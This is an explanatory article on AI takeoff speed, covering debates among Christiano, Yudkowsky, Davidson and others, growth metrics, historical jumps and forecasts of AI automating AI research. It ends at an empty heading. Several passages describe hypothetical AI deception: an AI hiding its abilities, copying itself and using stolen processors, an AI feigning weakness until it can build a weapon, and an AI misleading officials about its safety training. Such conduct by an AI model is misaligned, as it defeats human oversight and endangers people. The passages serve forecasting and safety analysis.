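# Fast and gradual AI takeoff, and how each generation of AI helps build and check the next

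## What takeoff means and how its speed is measured

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from broadly useful to far more capable than people. Its length and shape determine how much time people have to notice problems, try out safety methods and write laws. In most accounts, takeoff happens through intermediate systems, which are AIs able to do part of the work of building or checking a more capable AI. An intermediate system helps produce a successor, which then does more of the work on the next system. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and they disagree about how fast it will run and whether people will be able to keep checking the systems it produces.

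### Good's argument

The idea of takeoff goes back at least to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

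Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but the argument does not depend on the date. It also includes no estimate of how long the intelligence explosion would take. The closest it comes is a remark about cost. Good thought it fairly probable that, if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

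In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers rewrote the argument as a chain of premises. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, soon after that AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step holds unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. Chalmers used "soon after" to mean decades, but thought years would also be a reasonable reading and noted that some people would say days for the last step. Someone who accepts every premise can therefore hold almost any view about speed.

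Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster without necessarily getting better at design. Suppose chip designers double processor speed with every two years of work, and AI systems running on those processors take over the designing. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Chalmers pointed out that physics rules this out, and a real process would stop at some limit.

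### Duration and jumps

People use "fast" and "slow" to describe both takeoff speed and continuity. Takeoff speed refers to how long the takeoff lasts in calendar time. Continuity refers to whether capability rises in small steps or at some point jumps well above its earlier trend. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* treats speed and continuity as distinct factors, and all four combinations are possible.

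A takeoff can be both short and smooth. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson put about a 15% probability on AI going from being able to do a fifth of all cognitive tasks to all of them in under a year, even assuming progress has no sudden kinks. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away.

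In a written debate between two AI alignment researchers (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a short takeoff with a jump. In his scenario, a laboratory sets an AI to work on improving itself, and the results excite the developers, who give it ten times the computing power. The AI then builds a system that is deeply general where earlier ones were shallow. This new system hides its abilities, copies itself elsewhere and reaches superintelligence on stolen processors.

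A long, smooth takeoff would look more like the past three centuries. Davidson roughly guesses that machines may now do more than 80% of the cognitive work that people did in 1700, using methods that come nowhere near doing all of it. AI could automate today's tasks in the same piecemeal way over many decades. The remaining combination is a long takeoff with a jump. For example, AI might assist professionals for fifteen years without replacing them, and then a new learning method might lift it far above the old trend within months. The last part of the takeoff might still have to wait another decade for new chip factories.

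### Bostrom's durations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the best-known scale in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Takeoff there runs from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. As *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter, reports, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. (Three weeks falls between the first two.)

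Other writers used the same words for different durations. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted months as fast and years as slow, so a two-year takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale and slow on theirs. The endpoints are a bigger problem than the labels, because an AI that beats every human at some tasks and fails at others has no obvious date on which it reached human level. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra called both ends of the interval "very slippery".

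### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano avoided the problem in 2018 by measuring the world economy instead. He defined takeoff as slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which has no modern precedent, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. In the fast alternative, as Christiano described it, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

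A takeoff can count as "slow" by this test and still be very quick. An example from the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, raising the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from 1/81 to 1, raising the total from about 1.01 to 2. A little growth in human output would make that a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow, even though AI went from about 1% of the economy to three quarters of it in five years.

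Tripling each year is also roughly the growth rate of AI output above which a takeoff counts as fast. If AI output multiplies by *g* each year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output reaches 1/(*g* − 2), and total output has reached 2 by then only if *g* is 3 or less. If AI output grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling starts when total output is 1.125. Total output grew by only an eighth in the four years before that, so the takeoff counts as fast.

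Despite its name, a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense implies that AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. The reasoning is that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, and a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would still have nearly as much effect. If so, weaker systems will already have transformed the economy by the time the very powerful one arrives. If superintelligence arrives ten years from now, the economy might be changing beyond recognition by year seven on the slow path, while year nine on the fast path could look much like today.

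In an exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected to holding that date fixed, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later. Counted from the present, the large effects they predict therefore come later as well. On Yudkowsky's corrected graph, the slow curve starts to rise a bit before the fast one peaks, and it peaks afterwards. Cotra likewise expects slower takeoff to go with a later start. So the claim that slow takeoff brings large effects "sooner" is safe only if it means that they come before superintelligence. That order still matters in practice, since it determines whether governments and safety researchers will have encountered powerful AI before they have to deal with overwhelming AI.

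### The test against past growth

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) examines how unusual a fast takeoff would be by this standard. The research group used estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, going back to prehistory. For each date, it calculated how many years the latest doubling had taken and whether output had ever doubled before in at most four times as long.

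There were two exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, and no earlier doubling had taken 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, which included the beginning of agriculture around 9000 BC, and the record shows no earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. The Industrial Revolution was not an exception, so it was slow by Christiano's standard. A doubling in the 300 years after 1300 was nearly a third exception, but output had fallen over the previous two centuries, and an earlier doubling had been quick enough to rule it out.

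Both exceptions rest on the sparsest data. For the older one, AI Impacts had to extrapolate linearly from the growth rate of the preceding 15,000 years, which gave a doubling time of about 45,000 years. The check is decent evidence that economies with usable records speed up gradually. It is weaker evidence about a technology that could invent further technology, and farming, the best candidate for an earlier change on that scale, is one of the two exceptions.

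### When output moves too late

Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author on that check, came to think that economic output was the wrong thing to watch. His *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster economic growth and a point of no return, but the two may depend on different capabilities, and each follows its cause after its own delay. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to show that both the capabilities and the delays match.

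AI could gain great influence over events before it speeds up the whole economy. Speeding up the economy involves designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, and it requires AI that is cheaper than human labour. Steering a political faction might take only one very capable system, even if it costs a million dollars a day to run. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market. An AI with harmful aims might only need to persuade officials that its safety training had worked, despite warnings from a small group of critics.

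Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European expansion. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Cortés had conquered Mexico in two years. Yet world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth didn't pick up noticeably until around 1850. The parallel shows little more than that power can shift long before output does. Kokotajlo warned against relying on it and acknowledged that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates.

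Yudkowsky reached a similar view of output for a different reason. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep world GDP growing on trend until the world ends abruptly. If he is right, Christiano's test will classify the takeoff as fast no matter how gradually capability rose inside the laboratories.

In place of output, Kokotajlo's essay defines a slower takeoff by conditions in the period before the first major potential point of no return:

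- smaller failures serve as warnings before catastrophic ones
- the AI systems in use are diverse
- concern about AI risk is widespread
- progress is spread over many projects
- the world is already changing in strange and rapid ways

These conditions are closer to what people want to know when they ask about takeoff speed. However, two observers could disagree about whether the same events met them, a drawback Kokotajlo accepted.

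### Davidson's interval

Davidson's definition also uses a number, but it measures ability instead of output. In a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily do 20% of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could readily do all of them. Davidson's central guess was that this would take about three years. Davidson also tentatively guessed that AI would take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of tasks to doing over 95%, assuming that it does what people intend.

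The length of the interval depends on how far AI must advance between its start and end, and how quickly it does so. Davidson measured that advance in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training adjusted for better algorithms, and guessed that the end requires 10,000 times as much as the start. Effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during the interval and might grow a hundredfold. The interval would last a little under six years at the fivefold rate and two years at the hundredfold rate.

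These were Davidson's probabilities in 2023, all on the assumption that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100:

| What Davidson assumed or counted | Under 3 months | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the whole economy | 10% | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Tasks in AI research only | not given | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Whole economy, with much lower training requirements | not given | 40% | 70% | 90% |

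The second row is slower because it measures from an earlier starting point. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the general economy, so by the time it could do 20% of all tasks, it would already be speeding up its own development. The third row shows how much the probabilities depended on one uncertain input, the amount of computation needed to train an AI that can do everything. Davidson's median estimate was 10³⁶ arithmetic operations with the algorithms of 2020, and lowering it to about 10³¹ raised the chance of a takeoff under one year from 25% to 40%. Davidson said the probabilities were still in flux.

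Cotra has since proposed a measure that falls between ability and output. It counts how many years of progress in physical technology, at the pace of the past two decades, the world makes in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists. On a fast view, only software improves at first, and then centuries' worth of progress arrives within months. On a slow view, AI also has to automate the physical work it depends on, including chipmaking, and the same change takes some years. Many people who worry little about AI expect research to speed up only modestly, which amounts to no takeoff.

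None of these definitions can be used to measure progress from month to month, so researchers test the models themselves. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. A jump would appear on either measure as a model well above the earlier trend. Takeoff speed is harder to measure, because neither scale marks the point at which AI far exceeds people.

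## Whether capability will jump or climb

Whether capability jumps or climbs affects how people should prepare. If it jumps, safety methods will have to work the first time, on a system unlike any their designers could test. Scott Alexander points out in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that someone who expects a climb has less reason to settle every technical detail in advance and more reason to work on government and company policy.

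### The 2008 debate

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether AI capability would rise suddenly or gradually. Hanson expected AI to transform the world gradually, as farming and industry had. Gears led to steam engines, which led to railways, and life changed over decades, with no single moment when industrialisation happened. Hanson thought AI would likewise have many parts from many inventors, so no team would produce "the" AI on a particular date.

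Yudkowsky expected the change to take somewhere between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting. Better computers do little to improve the human researchers who develop them, but once AI does the research, every improvement also improves the researcher. Yudkowsky argued that such a loop should either stall, because each improvement yields less than the last, or keep accelerating. Steady growth like that of computer chips would require returns to diminish at just the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

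Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be human brains scanned into computers. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain scanning, which makes that prediction less likely. Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* argued for gradual change without relying on it. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

### Christiano's argument

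The argument runs as follows:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would be nearly as useful, both for economic growth and for military power.
3. People will pay for it and use it, because it is worth so much to them.
4. So extremely capable AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

The first step rests on how technologies usually develop. Most combine many smaller inventions and work tolerably well even when some are missing. A team that could do something well in a year could usually do it a bit less well in eleven months. Guns, for example, improved gradually, even though some of the individual inventions behind them appeared quite suddenly. Early guns were worse than crossbows. By the fifteenth century, the arquebus was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but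 it was slower and less accurate. Muskets and rifles came later.

The third step is that a company that could earn billions from an AI that does most of a job has no reason to wait for one that does all of it. Christiano thought AI would push economic growth to something like 50% a year before it reached 100%, and that getting from one to the other would probably take years, rather than months or decades.

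A technology can jump instead of climbing for two known reasons. Physics may allow no half-working version, or so few people may be working on the problem that a single team can make several advances in a row before anyone else makes one. Powered flight had some of both, since few people were trying and there is not much between gliding and flying. AI is not neglected in this way. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade. So anyone who expects a jump has to argue that intelligence itself has a threshold, and that systems just below it have little value.

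### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky argues that capability could jump, and the best-known comparison is with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists built at the University of Chicago in 1942. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. If each split causes an average of *k* more, a stray neutron that splits one atom leads to an average total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … splits, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. At *k* = 0.9 the total is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. Once *k* reaches 1, the sum has no limit and the reaction sustains itself.

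Yudkowsky (2021) accepts Christiano's first step but rejects the second, arguing that a precursor can contain nearly all of a technology and still have almost none of its effect. An almost critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the critical one, but it produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% more slowly than the first successful one.

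AI has had cases like this already. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, added little to earlier techniques, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, but only its second version was good enough to start replacing other methods. Yudkowsky also asked where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. That example is weaker because it concerns which competitor wins, and online shopping could have grown smoothly even while one shop took most of it.

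In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI wants something its operators would forbid. While it can conceal only 95% of what its actions mean, they would catch it, so it does nothing and appears well behaved. Once it is very sure it can conceal everything, it acts. A small gain in ability then changes its behaviour completely, without anyone having seen a milder version first.

However, the nuclear pile is a poor guide to whether weaker AI will be useful. A pile just short of critical is nearly useless because its only product is the chain reaction, but an AI that cannot keep improving itself could still write software or read X-rays, and people would pay for that. The concealment example avoids this weakness because it assumes only that there are some things an AI cannot safely attempt unless it can do them completely.

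### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's other main precedent is human evolution. Chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA but have far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. In Alexander's version of the argument, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little difference to the planet, but the second led to mathematics and spaceships. AI developers have also been scaling up their systems by large factors, and perhaps most of these increases will bring ordinary improvements while one brings a much larger jump in capability.

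The intermediate steps between chimpanzees and humans took about seven million years, or 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of the history of AI, counted from the mid-1950s, is one year. Alexander calls the comparison very unlikely and forced, but it shows how AI could go through intermediate steps before the world economy had time to double.

Christiano replied that a chimpanzee's survival depends very little on whether it can do science or pass on inventions, so simple improvements in those abilities could fail to evolve for millions of years. Once the abilities began to matter for survival, progress was rapid. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has no sales department. When it opens one, sales leap from nearly nothing to millions, but only because the company had ignored an obvious opportunity. AI developers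 want useful systems and test for usefulness all the time, so they should find such improvements as soon as they become possible.

Christiano accepted that his answer is weaker for differences among humans. John von Neumann was far better at mathematics than an average person, though their brains were about the same size, and human evolution did at least partly reward technical ability.

Yudkowsky agreed that optimising for generality should change the curve somewhat, but denied that this makes it smooth. He argued that evolution selected humans for chipping stone axes, carrying water and outwitting each other, yet the resulting brain was general enough for nuclear physics. A modest change to a chimpanzee-like design can therefore make many fields accessible at once. Christiano predicted that systems with most of the depth would appear first and have a modest share of the impact, and Yudkowsky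 thought he was presenting this specific prediction as if it were the natural default.

Human evolution shows that designs with very broad ability can be close to designs without it, but not that AI developers will find such a design before they build shallower systems that are already worth a lot of money. Alexander ended up thinking that the analogy deserves little weight, and noted that Yudkowsky kept using it even while urging people to reason about how AI works instead.

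### When improvement sustains itself

The pile is a better comparison for an AI working on itself. Suppose each improvement an AI makes lets it find, on average, *k* more of the same size. The arithmetic is the same as before. At *k* = 0.5, one improvement leads to a total of two, counting itself. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.99 it is a hundred. Engineers may have raised *k* by small amounts the whole time, with a little more computing power or slightly better training, but when it passes 1, the result changes from a boost that ends to growth that continues by itself.

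Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. The arithmetic partly supports this. Between *k* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.99, the total payoff from each improvement rises tenfold, so developers should notice research getting easier before *k* reaches the threshold. How much time that gives them depends on how quickly *k* is rising.

Growth can also be slow after the threshold is crossed. At *k* = 1.01, the number of improvements per round doubles every 70 rounds. If a round takes three months, because each new model needs a long training run, doubling takes about 17 years. If a round takes an hour, doubling takes about three days. The Chicago pile was barely past its own threshold, with *k* at about 1.0006, but its power doubled every two minutes because a generation of neutrons lasted about a tenth of a second on average. A sudden takeoff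 therefore needs either a large step past the threshold or short rounds.

Human researchers have long made discoveries that lead to further discoveries, so research was already sustaining itself before AI joined it. An AI that takes over part of the work speeds up this existing process. The threshold for self-sustaining research matters most for an AI working without people. Such an AI would change the pace abruptly only if it were much better at research than the combination of people and AI that came just before it.

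Yudkowsky thinks AI might greatly speed up technological progress. Minds that ran a million times as fast as human ones would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Human engineers took about 18 months for each doubling in the density of transistors on a chip, and these minds could do the same amount of thinking in 47 seconds. Each doubling would take them much longer than that, because they would still have to wait for experiments and factories, but there is no reason to expect it to still take 18 months. Christiano did not dispute that powerful AI would lead to runaway growth. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI that speeds up research a little will come early enough to change the world before then.

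### How a climb could look like a jump

Even if Christiano is right that AI ability rises smoothly, the economy might show almost no effect until very late. Yudkowsky expected AI to be able to drive cars before it reached superintelligence, but developers might build superintelligence before regulators allowed AI to drive. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would barely change when patients received it, because trials and approval already take most of the time. An AI that meant to cause a catastrophe would act without waiting for the approval that useful applications need.

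AI systems could also hide their progress. In one of Alexander's examples, an AI has an IQ of 200, doubles it every six months and believes it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to wait a year and pretend to be less able. People would see slower growth during that year than the AI's real ability would permit, and then the AI would build the weapon.

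Even honest and unregulated progress could seem abrupt if no one cares about most of the capability scale. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 changes everything. Historians might later plot both years on a perfectly regular curve, since the proportional gain was the same.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes takeoff from diffusion, which is how quickly existing capabilities transform the economy. Gradualists generally expect the two to move together, while people who expect a rapid takeoff think it could outpace diffusion, for example if AI progress sped up inside laboratories before much of it reached customers. Fast adoption of a series of modest improvements could also transform the economy without any jump in capability.

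### Jumps in past technologies

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts looked for jumps in individual technologies. The group collected nearly forty measures of progress, such as the height of buildings, the size of ships and the power of explosives, and calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new record represented. Ten events clearly advanced some measure by more than a century's worth, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the 1987 discovery of a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. AI Impacts found 53 other events with smaller or less certain jumps.

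If Christiano's general picture of technology is right, jumps this large should be rare and should mostly happen where a new physical principle replaces an old one. The record fits this well. Telegraph cables, for example, sent messages by electricity instead of carrying them by ship. But jumps do happen, and some mattered a great deal. The group also chose many of its measures because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often a typical technology has one. Given these results, though, it is hard to justify dismissing a jump in AI just because technology is usually gradual, or expecting one without a reason specific to AI.

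Whether nuclear weapons were a sudden jump depends on the measure. The energy released per kilogram of explosive jumped by the equivalent of thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts found no clear jump in the energy released per dollar, although its evidence on cost was weak. Fleets of bombers had already burned down cities with ordinary bombs by the time the first nuclear weapon was ready. AI might improve gradually if what matters is the price of getting a given amount of thinking done. But the jump in energy per kilogram is the relevant comparison if the important question is whether one system can do something that no number of weaker systems can.

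The same problem arises in tests of AI. Genewein and colleagues note that some apparent leaps in language models' abilities may come from the way researchers scored them. For example, a ten-step problem might earn a mark only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves the whole problem 11% of the time, since 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11. At 90% per step it solves 35% of such problems, at 95% it solves 60%, and at 99% it solves 90%. A gradual improvement in the steps can therefore look like a leap when researchers count only solved problems.

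Changing the score to give partial credit removes the leap from the graph, but in some real situations a partial solution is no use. For example, a plan to escape from a computer network still fails if the first eight steps work and the ninth does not. So the finding is evidence against claims that something mysterious happens inside the models, but much weaker evidence that the effects of AI will be gradual.

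### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An index that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, depends less on how any one of them is scored. New record scores on the index should stay fairly close to the earlier trend if capability is climbing, whereas a jump should put one of them far above that trend.

Suppose the best score had been rising by 14 points a year and a new model beat the record by five. That would be about four months of progress at the earlier rate. The smallest jumps that AI Impacts counted in other technologies equaled ten years of progress, which here would be 140 points. If a rival matched the new score within days, no single system would be pulling ahead. Several records in a row, each further above the old trend, would suggest that the climb was getting steeper.

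Christiano's view predicts steady gains on broad measures, several developers close to the front, and growing use of imperfect systems. The gains have been fairly steady so far. Genewein and colleagues report that performance has often improved predictably with more computing power, more data and larger models, although simple formulas for this have sometimes broken down. They also attribute most of the gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Systems well short of superintelligence are also doing valuable work. Genewein and colleagues report that AI recently moved a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. However, Christiano's argument also predicts that weaker AI will transform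 the world before much stronger AI exists, which is still untested because world output is nowhere near doubling in four years.

Yudkowsky's view makes less clear predictions for the same years. In 2021 he described the systems of the day as general in a "weirdly shallow" way, and doubted that shallow systems would double the economy before researchers found something deeper. The commercial success of such systems since then is some evidence that shallow generality is worth more than he suggested. But he never claimed that the period before the threshold would be full of jumps. He expected that people could look back at any takeoff and find earlier systems that seemed to lead up to it.

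A smooth record so far should therefore shift opinion towards Christiano, but not very far. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of seeing no large jump by the end of 2026 was 95% if Christiano is right and 70% if Yudkowsky is right. Someone who first thought the two views equally likely, and then saw no large jump by that date, should give Christiano's a probability of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%. More years of smooth progress at today's level of ability would add little, but smooth progress while AI takes over most AI research would be much stronger evidence, because that is when Yudkowsky expects the trend to break.

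Because the index averages over many benchmarks, it can hide a jump in a single ability, such as concealment. It also has no score that marks the point where an AI could do research without people, so a model could reach that point through steady progress as easily as through a sudden jump.

### *From AGI to ASI*

The Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues considers what happens after AI reaches human level. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as a median person on most cognitive tasks. To count as artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system has to outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

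They describe four routes from one to the other, which could all happen at once. Developers could keep scaling up computing power, models and data. Researchers could find a fundamentally better approach to building AI. Large numbers of human-level AIs could form organisations far more capable than their members. AI could also improve AI.

The third route is the main reason Genewein and colleagues doubt that progress would stop at human level. Even if no individual model got any smarter, more hardware and more efficient software would let people run millions of copies, each working faster than a person. AI would stall exactly at human level only if several obstacles all proved insurmountable. One possible obstacle is what they call the abstraction barrier, the possibility that models trained on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones. They give the example of a model trained only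 on writing from before Newton, which they say would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity.

Genewein and colleagues forecast, with "low confidence", that AI is more likely either to level off before AGI or to pass relatively smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI than to stop at human level. The forecast assumes that self-improvement does not dramatically accelerate progress, but they say that such an acceleration "cannot be ruled out" and could make the passage to ASI quite rapid. They are therefore not arguing that a hard takeoff, meaning a fast and abrupt one, is unlikely. Because the forecast partly assumes a smooth path, it adds little support to Christiano's side of the dispute.

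The report lends more support to Christiano's claim that weaker AI will change the world first. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task could fall at least fourfold a year if hardware and software keep improving at recent rates. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford to use abilities that AI already has, even if the most advanced models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues compare this to mechanical industrialisation, and suggest that people should prepare for a series of large changes instead of a single one on the day AGI arrives. They add that the saving could be smaller in competitive fields such as computer security, where attackers and defenders would both want the newest and most expensive models.

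There are no past cases of AI self-improvement to extrapolate from. It might taper off because research gets harder, or because nobody can devise tests quickly enough to tell whether a superhuman system has improved. It might instead accelerate until energy or chips run short. Genewein and colleagues propose looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", formulas fitted to the early stages of self-improvement that would predict when it levels off and how capable AI will be by then.

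## Which intermediate systems come first

AI already does part of the work of building better AI, and it does more with each generation. The order in which it takes on the rest matters for safety, because AI might learn to build more capable systems before it can help people check them.

### From writing code to building a successor

AI research includes many kinds of work, and an AI that does one of them well may be poor at another. They form a rough ladder, on which each step up leaves less for people to decide:

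| Work handed over | What the AI starts from | What it delivers | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | A description of the change, and the existing program | Working code | Decide what to build and review the result |
| Running a specified experiment | A written plan and a computing budget | A finished run with its measurements | Choose the experiment and interpret the result |
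| Choosing the next experiment | A research question and the results so far | A plan for the test most worth running | Set the question and decide when to drop it |
| Choosing the research problem | A broad aim, such as cheaper training | A research programme | Set the aim and divide up the computing power |
| Building a successor | Computing power and a set of limits | A trained and tested new model | Decide whether to start, stop or release it |

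Building a successor includes all the other work. The system has to write code, run experiments and choose between ideas, and then combine what it has learned in a training run that may be too expensive to repeat.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the same work between two jobs at AI companies. Research engineers write code, fix bugs, gather data and keep experiments from crashing. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. At the July 2025 workshop the report describes, AI seemed most useful for engineering. One successful researcher said that AI could do some well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours. Another participant had used his company's internal tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models.

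By September 2026, AI could run whole experiments. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

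The intern is far from reliable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's figures from November, when agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). So the ladder shows only a tendency, since an agent can be good at monitoring an experiment and still be bad at writing some of the code the company depends on.

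### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, describes the same progression with these milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
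- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

An Automated Coder would write the code and probably do much of the work of running experiments. A Superhuman AI Researcher would also have to choose experiments and problems well, and could probably build a successor. Top-Expert-Dominating AI could do all white-collar work, including work unrelated to AI.

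The definitions of the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher both compare AI working alone with humans working without AI. A company that reaches either milestone could therefore still get better results by keeping some of its staff, so human researchers might remain useful for a while.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes. At that point Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than anyone else in the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

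In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down by a substantial amount. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI had already sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Three months earlier, even in the fastest version of their model, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4%. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate behind the new forecast.

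Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher. "Research taste" here means skill at choosing what to try.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
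| Extend the growing speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates are fairly close together, but the methods are not independent. Most of them extend recent trends, so most of the dates would be later if the past year's acceleration turned out to be temporary. The February date also becomes later if the model is fitted to a smaller speed-up in May as well, because the effect of AI then grows more slowly.

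The group's record so far is a reason for some caution about its forecasts. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised this to about 75%. At 65%, the same takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, which is still very fast but would leave more time than the group had predicted.

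### METR's November update

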